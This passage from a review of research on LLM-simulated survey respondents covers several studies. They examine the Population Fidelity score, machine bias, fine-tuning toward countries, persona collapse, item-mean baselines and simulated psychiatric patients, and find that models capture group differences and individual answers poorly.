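In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues propose a score between 0 and 1 that separates these errors. Its three parts are all based on the normalized earth mover's distance, which for a yes/no question is the difference between two shares of "yes" answers.

Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance across all groups between the model's answers and the survey's. Model 1 misses groups A and C by 0.3 each and gets B right, so its average error is 0.2 and its accuracy is 0.80. Model 2 misses A and C by 0.2 each, for an accuracy of 0.87. Model 3 misses A and B by 0.3 each, so its accuracy is also 0.80.

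The other two parts ignore how close the model is to each group and look at the distances between groups:

| | A to B | A to C | B to C | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Model 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Da Silva and colleagues measure the amount of variation, which they call adaptability, by dividing the model's median distance by the survey's. If the ratio is above 1, they use its inverse, so a model that doubles the differences gets the same 0.5 as one that halves them. Model 1 gets 0. Model 2's ratio is 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, so its score is 0.60. Model 3 gets a perfect 1.

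Structure measures whether the same pairs of groups are close together or far apart in the model as in the survey. It is Spearman's rank correlation between the model's list of distances and the survey's, with negative values counted as 0. A and C are furthest apart in both the survey and Model 2, whose structure is 1. In Model 3, B and C are furthest apart, so the correlation is −0.5 and structure is 0. In Model 1, all pairs are equally far apart, so the correlation is undefined, and da Silva and colleagues set structure to 0 in such cases.

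The Population Fidelity Score is the geometric mean of the three parts:

Score = (accuracy × variation × structure)^(1/3)

| | Accuracy | Variation | Structure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Model 3 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary average would give Model 3 a score of 0.60, because its good accuracy and perfect variation would make up for mixing up the groups. The geometric mean prevents this, since a zero in any part makes the score zero. Da Silva and colleagues chose it because they consider all three parts necessary.

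The score is very sensitive when one of its parts is close to zero. A model with an accuracy of 0.83, a variation of 0.5 and a structure of 0.01 scores 0.16, but it would score 0 if its structure were 0. A difference of 0.01 in a correlation is usually due to chance, so small gaps between low scores mean little, and the three parts are more informative than the combined score.

The score also doesn't measure the direction of differences. A model that gave 80%, 50% and 20% would swap groups A and C but get all the distances between groups right. Its variation and structure would both be 1, its accuracy 0.60 and its score 0.84, which is higher than Model 2's. A tester should also check that the groups' averages are in the right order. This flaw raises the scores of some bad models, so it can't explain the low scores that da Silva and colleagues found.

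### Machine bias

The data and prompts come from an earlier study, *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, 2025), which compared several models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B, with respondents to the World Values Survey. The study used four questions, about happiness, left-right political position, attendance at religious services, and trust in other people. The survey responses came from Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States, and from three rounds between 1995 and 2018.

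Boelaert and colleagues sorted the respondents into groups by country, survey round, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They merged rare combinations until every group had at least 20 people, which left 687 groups, or 639 for political position. They then gave the model an interview for each group, with the questions about age, education and so on already answered, and had it answer the final question.

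Most predictions were worse than those of a simple regression on the same demographic characteristics, and only slightly better than a random reshuffling of the survey answers. The models' answers also varied too little between cells. For happiness, the median distance between two cells was 0.115 in the survey but 0.033 in Mixtral's answers, about 29% as large.

A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer is right only about the groups that hold that view. Boelaert and colleagues found this pattern. A cell's distance from the model's average answer explained up to 95% of the variation in error, and it mattered more than demographic characteristics in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question.

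Each model had a strong bias on each topic, but the direction of the bias changed from topic to topic with no apparent logic. The researchers call this pattern machine bias, to distinguish it from a social bias that consistently favours a group such as the young or the educated.

### Enough variation in the wrong places

Boelaert and colleagues describe machine bias as mainly a lack of variation. If that were the whole problem, a model that varied more would be a better simulator. Da Silva and colleagues tested this by adding the measure of structure. They first reproduced the earlier study's main results by running its saved answers through their own code.

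They then tested six open models with between 2 and 31 billion parameters, including Google's Gemma 4 and Meta's Muse Glimmer. They used three versions of each model, one as released, one trained further towards Germany, and one trained further towards Mexico. Two sets of answers from Mixtral brought the number of versions to 20. Testing each version on four questions with two methods (token probabilities and sampled answers) gave 160 combinations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, tested with sampled answers only, brought the total to 164.

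Median accuracy across the combinations was 0.83, and median structure was 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three parts in 159 combinations, and variation was the lowest in the other five. In 30 combinations the correlation was zero or slightly negative, so the total score was zero.

An accuracy of 0.83 is lower than that of a prediction that ignores groups. Da Silva and colleagues used the average response distribution of all cells in the survey as the prediction for every cell, as Model 1 does in the example. This baseline had an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.92, depending on the question. It matched or beat the models in 157 of the 164 combinations, and the typical model's error was 56% larger than the baseline's.

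The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the baseline uses the survey's own average, which the models had to guess. A model could know a lot about differences between groups and score below the baseline because its answers were all shifted in one direction. The comparison still shows that high accuracy is no evidence of such knowledge. The low structure scores are better evidence that the knowledge is missing, since shifting every group's average by the same amount would not change the differences between them.

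The answers from the released versions of the models usually varied too little, as in the earlier study. Excluding Mixtral, this happened in 43 of 52 combinations, including every one for happiness and political position. In the other nine, all about religious attendance or trust, the models exaggerated the differences. Only one of these nine had a structure correlation above 0.1, so too little variation does not seem to be the main fault. The differences in the models' answers were mostly not between the kinds of people who actually differ.

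The results for Terra are more encouraging. It scored 0.73 on religious attendance, 0.42 on trust, 0.37 on happiness and 0.27 on political position. Da Silva and colleagues scored GPT-3's saved answers in the same way and got 0, 0.22, 0.25 and 0.32. When they repeated the comparison within 30 categories, such as one country or one age range, Terra had better structure in 109 of 120 cases but better variation in only 25. The two models differ in too many ways for us to know what caused the improvement. Still, the median of 0.06 comes mostly from small open models, many of them versions with extra training, so it may understate what the strongest current models can do.

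Structure was also the most common weakness within the categories. Scores were lower for younger people than for older ones, averaging 0.22 for those under 25 and 0.32 for those 75 and over. Students had the lowest average, at 0.17. The averages for students and the oldest group are uncertain because both groups had few cells.

### Training a model towards one country

If a model represents Mexicans badly, an obvious remedy is to train it further on Mexican answers. Da Silva and colleagues tried this with an existing method called CultureLLM. It takes 50 questions from the World Values Survey, adds paraphrases of them, and pairs each with an answer derived from the country's overall results. They trained two versions of each of the six open models, one on German answers and one on Mexican answers. The training data did not include the four test questions.

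On average, the training did not improve the Population Fidelity Score. German training raised the score across all cells in 21 of 48 comparisons and lowered it in 23, with a mean change of −0.024. Mexican training raised it in 19 of 48 and lowered it in 23, with a mean change of −0.014. The mean changes were also slightly negative when da Silva and colleagues counted only German cells for German training and only Mexican cells for Mexican training.

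The likely reason is that CultureLLM trains a model to give one answer per question for a whole country. The model learns how Germans answer, but nothing in its training data shows that a 20-year-old German student and a 75-year-old German widow answer differently. Consistent with this, the median of the variation measure fell from 0.75 to 0.50 among German cells after German training, and from 0.62 to 0.42 among Mexican cells after Mexican training. Structure hardly changed. The models did learn the training answers well.

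Mexican training did bring the average answer for Mexicans closer to the survey, by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a test of national averages would have shown this as an improvement. German training would have failed even that test, because it moved the average answer for Germans 0.084 further from the survey.

The averages hide large differences between models. German training raised the largest Gemma model's score for happiness among Germans by 0.37 but hardly changed its average answer. Muse Glimmer improved slightly on average with both kinds of training, while the smallest Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, got worse with both.

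If the single answer per question is to blame, training on whole response distributions should do less damage. Da Silva and colleagues tried two such methods on the smallest Qwen model:

| Version of the model | Training target | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| As released | None | 0.26 |
| German training | One answer per question | 0.16 |
| Mexican training | One answer per question | 0.09 |
| SimLLCultureDist | Response distributions of 46 countries | 0.33 |
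| SubPOP | Response distributions of 22 US groups | 0.17 |

Training on country distributions did best, which supports the explanation, but the result was mixed. Scores rose in three of eight combinations, fell in three, and were zero before and after in two. Two of the three gains were on the trust question, which was in that method's training data for four of the five countries. SubPOP, the only one of these methods that trains on differences between demographic groups, did poorly. Its groups were all American, so this shows only that what a model learns about groups in one country may not carry over to others.

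### How much of the failure comes from the test

Chance probably lowers the structure scores. The happiness question had 26,981 respondents in 687 cells, or about 39 per cell. At that size, the noise floor for an evenly split yes/no question is about nine percentage points, so even a model that matched the true opinion of every cell would not reproduce all the measured differences between cells. Da Silva and colleagues don't estimate how high a structure score such a model could reach.

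A related study, *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), shows how to estimate this. It compares distances between demographic groups in a survey with distances inside a language model, in one of the components that pass information between words. It simulates two independent samples of respondents at the real sample sizes and correlates the distances between groups in one with those in the other. It also correlates the model distances calculated from different halves of its prompts. The square root of the product of these two correlations is the highest correlation that could be expected between the survey and the model, and it was between 0.84 and 0.96. The study used dozens of questions, so the maximum for a single question with 39 people per cell is probably lower.

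But chance can't explain all of the shortfall. Terra scored 0.73 on religious attendance, which requires a structure of at least 0.38 because neither of the other two parts can exceed 1. Most models were close to zero on that question, even though Terra's result shows that a much better one was possible. With sampled answers, no model scored above 0.49 on the other three questions, and chance may explain more of the shortfall there.

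The amount of variation depended heavily on the elicitation method. The smallest Qwen model slightly exaggerated differences in trust with sampled answers (a ratio of 1.04) but understated them with token probabilities (0.81). One probable reason is that sampling a single answer per respondent adds chance differences between cells, while using token probabilities does not. Comparisons of variation therefore make sense only within one method. Da Silva and colleagues did not test stated percentages, which matched populations best in several earlier comparisons, so a model might contain more information about group differences than these answers show.

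Even the software can change the results. Da Silva and colleagues reran the original prompts on a compressed copy of Mixtral, using different software. The errors stayed practically the same when they used token probabilities, but when they sampled answers, the average error on the trust question fell by 0.135, which is larger than most of the effects in the study.

The layout of the options can also cause errors. For three of the four questions, the prompt listed lettered options, always in the same order. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested 43 models on a US census survey and found that the order and labels of the options largely determined the answers. Many models favoured whichever option was labelled "A". When the researchers randomised the order, the answers became close to uniformly random, whatever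 the model's size. A model that mostly picks "A" would show little variation between groups even if it had some knowledge of them.

The test is also narrow. It covers four questions and five countries, and all prompts were in English, including those for Germans, Mexicans and Russians. The groups are coarse, with only three levels of education, for example. They leave out religion and party, although Hu and colleagues found in SimBench that models did worst on groups defined by religiousness or politics. The structure scores stayed low when da Silva and colleagues changed the details of the formula, but nobody has yet shown that they are also low for other questions and countries.

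### Answers that go together

The Population Fidelity Score treats each question separately, but in real populations, answers to different questions are related. Countries where religion matters more may also put more weight on obedience, and support for one policy often goes with opposition to another. Social scientists use such patterns to describe cultures, so a simulated survey without them would be of little use for that purpose.

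A model can get these relations badly wrong even when its errors on each question are small. Suppose that groups A, B and C agree with one statement at 20%, 50% and 80%, and with another at 45%, 50% and 55%. Groups that agree more with the first statement also agree more with the second, and the correlation between the two is 1. A model predicts the first statement perfectly but gives 55%, 50% and 45% for the second. Its average error over all six figures is only 3.3 percentage points, but the correlation in its predictions is −1.

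Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether models reproduce such correlations. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. They compared two ways of making Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answer as a member of each group. In the first, they described the person in the prompt, which is called giving the model a persona. In the second, they used OpinionGPT, versions of the same model that other researchers had trained on posts from Reddit forums such as AskAGerman and AskConservatives.

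Williams and colleagues sampled 500 answers to each question for each group. For the 175 questions with ordered or numerical options, they calculated each group's mean answer and then the correlation between every pair of questions across the ten groups. They did the same for the real respondents, then correlated the model's list of correlations with the human one. A result of 1 means that the same pairs of questions are correlated in both, and 0 means that the two lists are unrelated.

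They also estimated the worst and best results to expect. For the worst, they shuffled the groups' mean answers separately for each question, which destroys any relation between questions. For the best, they split the real respondents into two random halves and compared the halves.

| | Average distance per question (lower is better) | Match of correlations between questions | Match of correlations between topics |
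|---|---|---|---|
| Personas | 0.219 | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.198 | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Shuffled survey | | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| Two halves of the survey | | 0.999 | 0.997 |

OpinionGPT came closer than personas to people's answers on single questions for eight of the ten groups, but personas came closer on the relations between questions. A tester who looked only at distances on single questions would therefore have preferred OpinionGPT, even though it was worse at reproducing those relations. Both methods were much nearer to the shuffled survey than to the real one. Noise in the human data can't explain this, because the two halves of the survey agreed almost perfectly.

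The advantage of personas was less clear when Williams and colleagues measured how much the model's correlations differed in size from the human ones. On this measure, OpinionGPT did slightly better for single questions, with a typical error of 0.64 compared with 0.68 for personas. Personas did better on both measures when the researchers combined the questions into 12 topics, such as security or religious values.

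Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT loses the relations because it uses a separately trained version of the model for each group, and these versions can diverge. With personas, one model produces all the answers, so the groups have more in common. They did not test this explanation. But personas reduced disagreement within groups. For 17 of the 193 questions, the liberal persona gave the same answer every time.

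These results come from a single small model, and reversing the order of the options moved its average answer by about a fifth of the scale. Williams and colleagues balanced this by reversing the order in half of the prompts, but a model this sensitive to order may have limited ability to express opinions. Larger models could do better.

The method also tests groups, not individuals. It checks whether groups that score high on one question also score high on another, and it uses only ten groups, some of which overlap. The same relation need not hold among individuals. Richer countries might be less religious on average, for example, even if richer people within each country were not. To test individuals, Williams and colleagues suggest having a model complete whole questionnaires, with each answer depending on the earlier ones, and calculating correlations across them.

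## Why convincing simulated individuals can form a wrong population

A researcher can simulate a population by describing, say, 1,000 people to a model, collecting an answer from each simulated person, and counting the answers. The totals can be wrong even if every simulated person is convincing. An answer is convincing if someone who fits the description could have given it, but the totals are right only if each answer is as common among the simulated people as it would be among real ones.

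### Averages, spread and individual answers

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, distinguish three levels at which simulated people can match real ones. Item-mean fidelity requires the average prediction for each question to match the average human answer, called the item mean. Distributional fidelity, which the earlier survey comparisons measured, also requires the whole spread of answers to match. Individual fidelity requires each prediction to match the answer of the person it stands for.

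Suppose that four people rate a new park from 0 to 10, and a researcher has two sets of predictions:

| | Anna | Ben | Clara | David | Mean | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | |
| Same prediction for everyone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Shuffled ratings | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Giving everyone a 5 gets the item mean right but removes all disagreement. The shuffled ratings have the right mean and distribution, but every rating is assigned to the wrong person. A council could use them to find out how many residents dislike the park, but not whether Anna dislikes it.

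The shuffled ratings still have a larger average error than the constant prediction. Scoring predictions person by person therefore favors predictions close to the average, which make the simulated population too uniform. A model with little information about individuals can't both minimize error and produce the right spread.

Few researchers test how closely simulated people match the individuals they represent. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that supported the use of simulated people. Of these, 35 tested only averages, 11 tested distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. None of those 6 compared the model with a baseline that predicts the average answer to each question for everyone.

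### How much models predict about individuals

To measure individual fidelity, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the item mean from every human answer and every prediction. The resulting deviations show how far a person's answer is above or below the average for a question, and how far above or below it the model predicted. The squared correlation between the two sets of deviations is the share of the variance in people's deviations that the model explains. Predicting the item means accurately doesn't raise a model's score on this measure.

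They applied it to four public datasets:

- **Twin-2K-500** has 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, preferences and background.
- **The Megastudy** tested people from the same pool in a series of new studies.
- **ANES** is a US election survey. The predictions are the ones GPT-3 made for Argyle and colleagues' *Out of One, Many*.
- **SocSci210** collects 210 social science experiments. Its model, Socrates, had trained on 170 of them, and the results below come from the other 40.

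| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline's accuracy | Deviations explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Socrates | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

Accuracy is out of 100, but its definition differs between datasets, so it can only be compared within a row. The baseline, which uses no information about the person, beat the model in every row. Like the survey-average baseline in *Population Fidelity*, it uses real averages that the models had to guess. This advantage matters less for the last column. When Ahn and colleagues removed the model's errors about the averages in the Megastudy, the share of deviations explained rose only from 4.4% to 5.7%.

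The models did capture something about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each Megastudy participant's predictions to someone else in the same study, the share explained never exceeded 0.04% in 10,000 repetitions.

People don't always give the same answer twice, so even an ideal model couldn't explain every deviation. Twin-2K-500 shows how much a model could explain, because participants answered some questions again about four weeks later. About 61% of the variance in their deviations was stable across both answers, and the other 39% was noise. The model explained about 5% of the variance, compared with the 61% that was possible.

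A general tendency to give high or low answers accounted for only 6 of the 61 percentage points of stable signal. The other 55 came from people's reactions to particular questions, as when someone who likes most food dislikes olives. The model recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of these specific reactions. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of the specific reactions.

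The model did much better on politics. The specific reactions it recovered made up 13.4% of the variance in deviations on ten questions about support for policies, but 0.4% on 29 other questions, even though people's reactions were nearly as stable on those. Political views may be easier to infer from a description of a person.

#### Better descriptions, newer models and more training

More detailed personas helped only a little. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the deviations with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographic characteristics, and 4.4% with a full record of the person's earlier survey answers. Newer models with the full record, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explained between 2.2% and 3.4%.

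The records contained more information than the language models used. A simple regression on the same records explained 9.0% of the deviations in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models did. But the regression also learned from other participants' answers to each question, so the comparison doesn't show what a language model could achieve without those answers.

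Further training on people's answers made individual predictions worse. The Megastudy trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, which raised the typical spread of its predictions from 63% of the human spread to 93%. Judged by spread alone, this would be a great success. But the specific reactions it recovered fell from 4.3% of the variance to 1.7%, and the average gap between the model's mean answer to an item and the human mean grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. The trained model's answers varied almost as much as people's, but around the wrong averages and with less relation to the individuals they were supposed to represent.

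Training also carried over poorly to new topics. One version of Socrates explained 7.6% of the deviations in the experiments it had trained on but only 0.7% in the others. GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, explained 1.8% in those other experiments.

### What "85% as accurate" means

The best-known claim about simulated individuals comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. In Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, they reported that the simulated people reproduced the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own when asked again. Recent work, including *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*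 (2026), still cites the figure.

The 85% is the model's accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency, so the share of correct predictions is lower. If participants repeat 80% of their answers two weeks later and the model predicts 68% correctly, its score is 68/80, or 85%. The division is reasonable because nobody should expect a model to match a person's answers more often than the person does. However, it doesn't remove the credit a model gets for predicting the most common answer.

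Suppose that 70% of people say "yes" to each question in a survey, and that people repeat 80% of their answers when asked again. A model that says "yes" for everyone is right 70% of the time. Dividing that by the 80% repeat rate gives a score of 87.5%, which is higher than the 85% even though the model uses no information about any individual.

The revised abstract of Park and colleagues includes a more useful comparison, between simulated people based on different kinds of information. Those based only on demographic characteristics scored 74%, those based on questionnaires 82%, those based on interviews 83%, and those based on both questionnaires and interviews 86%. Detailed information about a person therefore added 8 to 12 points, and a two-hour interview raised the score about as much as a questionnaire did.

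Ahn and colleagues did not rescore these data, so we don't know how well the item-mean baseline would have done. In Twin-2K-500, which has a similar measure, the baseline reached 92.6% of participants' own consistency, while the language model, which explained about 5% of people's deviations, reached 89.0%. A score of 85% is therefore possible with very little knowledge of individuals, though the gain over demographics suggests that the interviews did provide some.

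### Persona collapse

Someone who only needs population figures could accept predictions matched to the wrong people, as long as the overall distribution is right. But in three of Ahn and colleagues' four datasets, the typical spread of the predictions was only 49% to 63% of the human spread. In the fourth, ANES, the spread was about right.

People also differ in their combinations of answers, which the spread of answers to each question doesn't capture. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested these combinations with 1,144 personas, each with up to 26 characteristics such as age, politics, hobbies and appearance. As each persona, eight models answered a 44-question personality test, judged 131 ethical scenarios and wrote short self-introductions.

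Xiao and colleagues treated each person's 44 answers as a point in 44-dimensional space. They used three measures to compare the distribution of points for simulated people with that for the 2,058 real people in Twin-2K-500.

**Coverage** is the share of real people who have a simulated person nearby. For each real person *j*, "nearby" means no further away than the *k*-th nearest other real person:

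Coverage = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*d*ⱼ ≤ *r*ⱼ]

Here *N* is the number of real people, *d*ⱼ is the distance from person *j* to the nearest simulated person, and *r*ⱼ is the distance to the *k*-th nearest real person. The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

**Uniformity** shows whether the simulated people form clusters. It uses the Hopkins statistic:

*H* = Σ*u* / (Σ*u* + Σ*w*)

Here, *u* is the distance from a random point in the space to the nearest simulated person, and *w* is the distance from a simulated person to their nearest neighbour. If the people are scattered randomly, the two distances are similar on average, so *H* is about 0.5. If the people form tight clusters, most random points land in the gaps between clusters, so *u* tends to be larger than *w* and *H* rises. For example, *H* is 0.75 when the average *u* is 3 and the average *w* is 1. If the people are spaced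 in a regular grid, *H* is close to 0.

**Complexity** estimates how many independent ways people differ, based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours, while on a flat surface it quadruples them. The estimate for one person is

Dimension = −1 / [(1/(*k* − 1)) Σ ln(*r*ₗ / *r*ₖ)]

where *r*ₗ is the distance to the *l*-th nearest neighbour and the sum runs from *l* = 1 to *k* − 1.

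These are the results for real people and four of the eight models:

| | Coverage | Uniformity (*H*) | Complexity | Agreement with assigned traits | Gap between high and low personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

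No model came close to real people on all three measures. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage but only half the human complexity. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model designed for role-play, would look excellent if coverage weren't measured, because its simulated people were varied and evenly spread. But few of them resembled anyone in the human sample. Xiao and colleagues call the general loss of variety "persona collapse."

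Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 raised coverage and complexity only slightly, and both stayed far below the human level. A larger simulation would therefore mostly add more personas of the same kinds.

#### Faithful personas and exaggerated traits

The last two columns of the table show how closely the models followed the personas. Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of five personality traits. Agreement is the rank correlation between the assigned level and the test score. The gap is the difference in average score between personas assigned high and low levels of a trait, divided by the typical variation within those groups (Cohen's *d*).

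All five models with an agreement above 0.9 also had gaps above 6, the largest being 13.7. Xiao and colleagues point out that human groups typically differ by 0.1 to 0.5 on such traits, and that personality researchers would call even a gap of 2 huge. A model can reliably keep highly sociable personas above unsociable ones by pushing the two groups to opposite ends of the scale. Each persona then clearly matches its description, but the population is far more extreme than a human one.

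Comparing the high and low personas with ordinary human groups is too harsh, because the personas differ on the trait by design. It would be fairer to compare them with real people sorted by their score on the trait. If the trait follows a bell curve, the gap between the top and bottom thirds is about 4. By that standard, the gaps for Qwen3-4B and CoSER-Llama-8B look ordinary, but the five most faithful models still exaggerate the difference, with gaps of 7.7 to 13.7.

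The personas may also have caused some of the clustering, since three fixed levels per trait produce separate groups. But they are unlikely to explain all of it, because Qwen3-32B's answers also formed clusters when it received the real participants' profiles.

#### Training for role-play

Extra role-play training on characters from literature made Llama-3.1-8B's simulated populations narrower. The resulting model, CoSER-Llama-8B, had a coverage of 0.16, compared with 0.47 for the original, and chose the middle option for 84% of its answers on the personality test. Yet on the ethical scenarios it used the widest range of answers of any model tested, whereas Qwen3-4B gave the same answer for every persona on 17 of the 131 questions. Variety on one task is therefore weak evidence of variety on another.

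The study's human sample is American, while the personas come from many countries. Xiao and colleagues expect a worldwide sample to make the models look worse. They also deliberately combined characteristics to create unusual people, so their personas don't represent any real population. Most of the models were small, and none was a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

#### More detail can make personas more alike

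Adding detail to personas can make them more alike. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) added education, decision-making style and background to simple personas that had only an age and a gender, and measured how far apart the personas were in the models' internal representations. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance between personas was about 60% smaller for the richest personas than for the simplest.

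Simple personas also gave better predictions in a marketing test. Those with only an age and a gender averaged 61.8% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for detailed customer profiles generated by a model and 50.7% for profiles written by experts.

This seems to conflict with Ahn and colleagues' finding that detail improved predictions, at least slightly. The source of the details probably explains the difference. Each of Ahn and colleagues' personas contained a real participant's own records, which can help predict that person's answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used combinations of characteristics and typical customers, and these invented details may only give the model more stereotypes to follow.

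### Plausible patients

The same problem appears in mental health simulations, where a rule can check each case. In the single-author preprint *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7) fill in questionnaires as psychiatric patients from 120 demographic groups. For each group, the prompt described the patient either in a clinician's words or in the patient's own. Each model answered 30 times per version, for a total of 28,800 assessments.

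The main questionnaire was the PHQ-8, which asks about eight symptoms of depression and has a maximum score of 24. A score of 10 or more is the usual threshold for considering treatment. Keough checked the 9,590 simulated patients above this threshold against a rule based on the American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5. Under this rule, a patient with a high total must also have a substantial score for low mood or loss of interest. The rule held for 97.3% of these patients.

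This result is not very impressive because the rule is lenient. When Keough randomly redrew the symptom scores from each model's usual answers, keeping each patient's total the same, about 90% of the resulting patients still passed. Three models did clearly better than chance, but GLM-4.7 did not. No clinician reviewed the cases, so we know only that they pass one formal check.

The simulated population was much less accurate. To compare the patients with US health survey data, Keough used only those whose gender matched their sex at birth, because the survey has no figures for transgender people. Of these simulated patients, 18.2% reached the threshold, compared with 7.5% of American adults. The share ranged from 9.4% for DeepSeek-V3 to 23.6% for Gemini-3-Flash. Average scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group with survey data. Some differences between groups in the survey also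 disappeared, such as Black adults scoring slightly higher on average than White adults.

The most common score among real adults is 0, but among the simulated patients it was 8. More than half of the simulated patients scored between 5 and 9, a range that contains only 15% of adults. Writing the most typical adult every time would not produce these scores. The models might have written a typical patient instead, but Keough's design can't confirm this.

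#### How far the comparison holds

The size of the error depends on which real people are used for comparison, a group Keough calls the anchor. The survey covers ordinary households, but the prompts describe a health screening, where people tend to have more symptoms. About half of the excess remained when the simulated scores were compared with those of primary-care patients, and the simulated scores were too low when compared with those of people entering treatment for severe depression.

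The main survey data are from 2005 to 2018, and depression has since become more common. With data from 2021 to 2023, the excess shrank by about one point but remained in every group. Respondents in the newer data also entered their answers on a computer instead of speaking to an interviewer, which may make it easier to admit to symptoms.

The design also weighted every combination of characteristics equally, so the simulated patients didn't have the same mix of race and income as American adults. This difference affects the comparison of 18.2% with 7.5%, but it can't explain why the scores were too high within each group.

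The 30 answers for a group all came from the same short description, while the real people in that group have very different lives. Keough therefore makes no claim about whether the simulated patients vary as much as real ones. This caveat also applies to the 18.2%, because the share of people above a threshold depends on variation as well as on the average. It applies to the absence of severe cases too. None of the 14,400 simulated patients in the comparison scored 20 or more, though about 85 would have done so at the real rate. A prompt that asked for many different people might have produced some severe cases.

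The findings about average scores are the most reliable. They mean that a clinic using these simulations to plan its services would expect far too many patients with mild or moderate depression, even though hardly any individual case would look wrong.

### Asking for a whole population at once

A researcher can ask a model for the whole group's response distribution instead of simulating people one by one. Asking for the distribution worked much better in earlier comparisons such as *When Synthetic Users Fail*, probably because a model that simulates one person at a time tends to give the most probable answer every time.

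Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, tested both approaches on behaviour. They used 12 studies of websites, apps and diagrams in which 3,431 people had looked at an image and clicked where they would go to complete a task. GPT-4.1 received the images, the tasks and a list of places to click. In one version, it played each participant separately. In the other, it received a description of the whole sample, a "mega-persona", and predicted the number of clicks on each place.

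| | Real people | Whole sample in one prompt | One person per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places clicked at least once, per task | 9.0 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Disagreement (normalized entropy, 0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance from people's clicks | | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Tasks with a significant difference from people | | 53% | 96% |

When GPT-4.1 simulated people one at a time, nearly all of them clicked on the same place, even though their personas differed. Asking the model for the whole sample restored much of the variety, but the predictions were still poor. The model correctly identified the most popular place in 71% of tasks, but usually gave it far too many clicks. It also missed other places that many people had clicked and added some that nobody had clicked.

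The extra variety therefore didn't come from an accurate model of how people differ. Removing the description of the sample made no significant difference to the predicted clicks. Replacing GPT-4.1 with the newer GPT-5.2 and letting it reason first increased the variety further but did not bring the clicks significantly closer to people's. Kuric and colleagues conclude that the whole-sample approach is no more useful in practice than the other. This is a strong conclusion, given how much the two approaches differed in their own results. All three researchers also work for UXtweak, which sells tools for research with real users.

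Results for survey questions are more promising. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* presents a system that uses no interviews or records of individuals. On questions held out from surveys it was trained on, its average total variation distance from people's answers was 0.045, compared with 0.051 for a statistical model based on demographics and 0.056 for using the national figure for every group. On a set of new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the system (0.033 compared with 0.047). Simulated individuals are therefore not necessary for estimating how a group will answer a question.

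Simulated individuals are still necessary for some purposes, because a separate distribution for each question doesn't show which answers belong to the same person. If half of a town supports a new tax and half supports a new road, the share that supports both could be anything from zero to 50%. Drawing individual answers at random from the predicted percentages, as Meister and colleagues suggest, doesn't solve this, because separate draws make answers to different questions unrelated within each group. A researcher who wants to know how many people support both would have to ask the model for that combination directly, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each added question.

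## How pooling people hides minorities in training and in test scores

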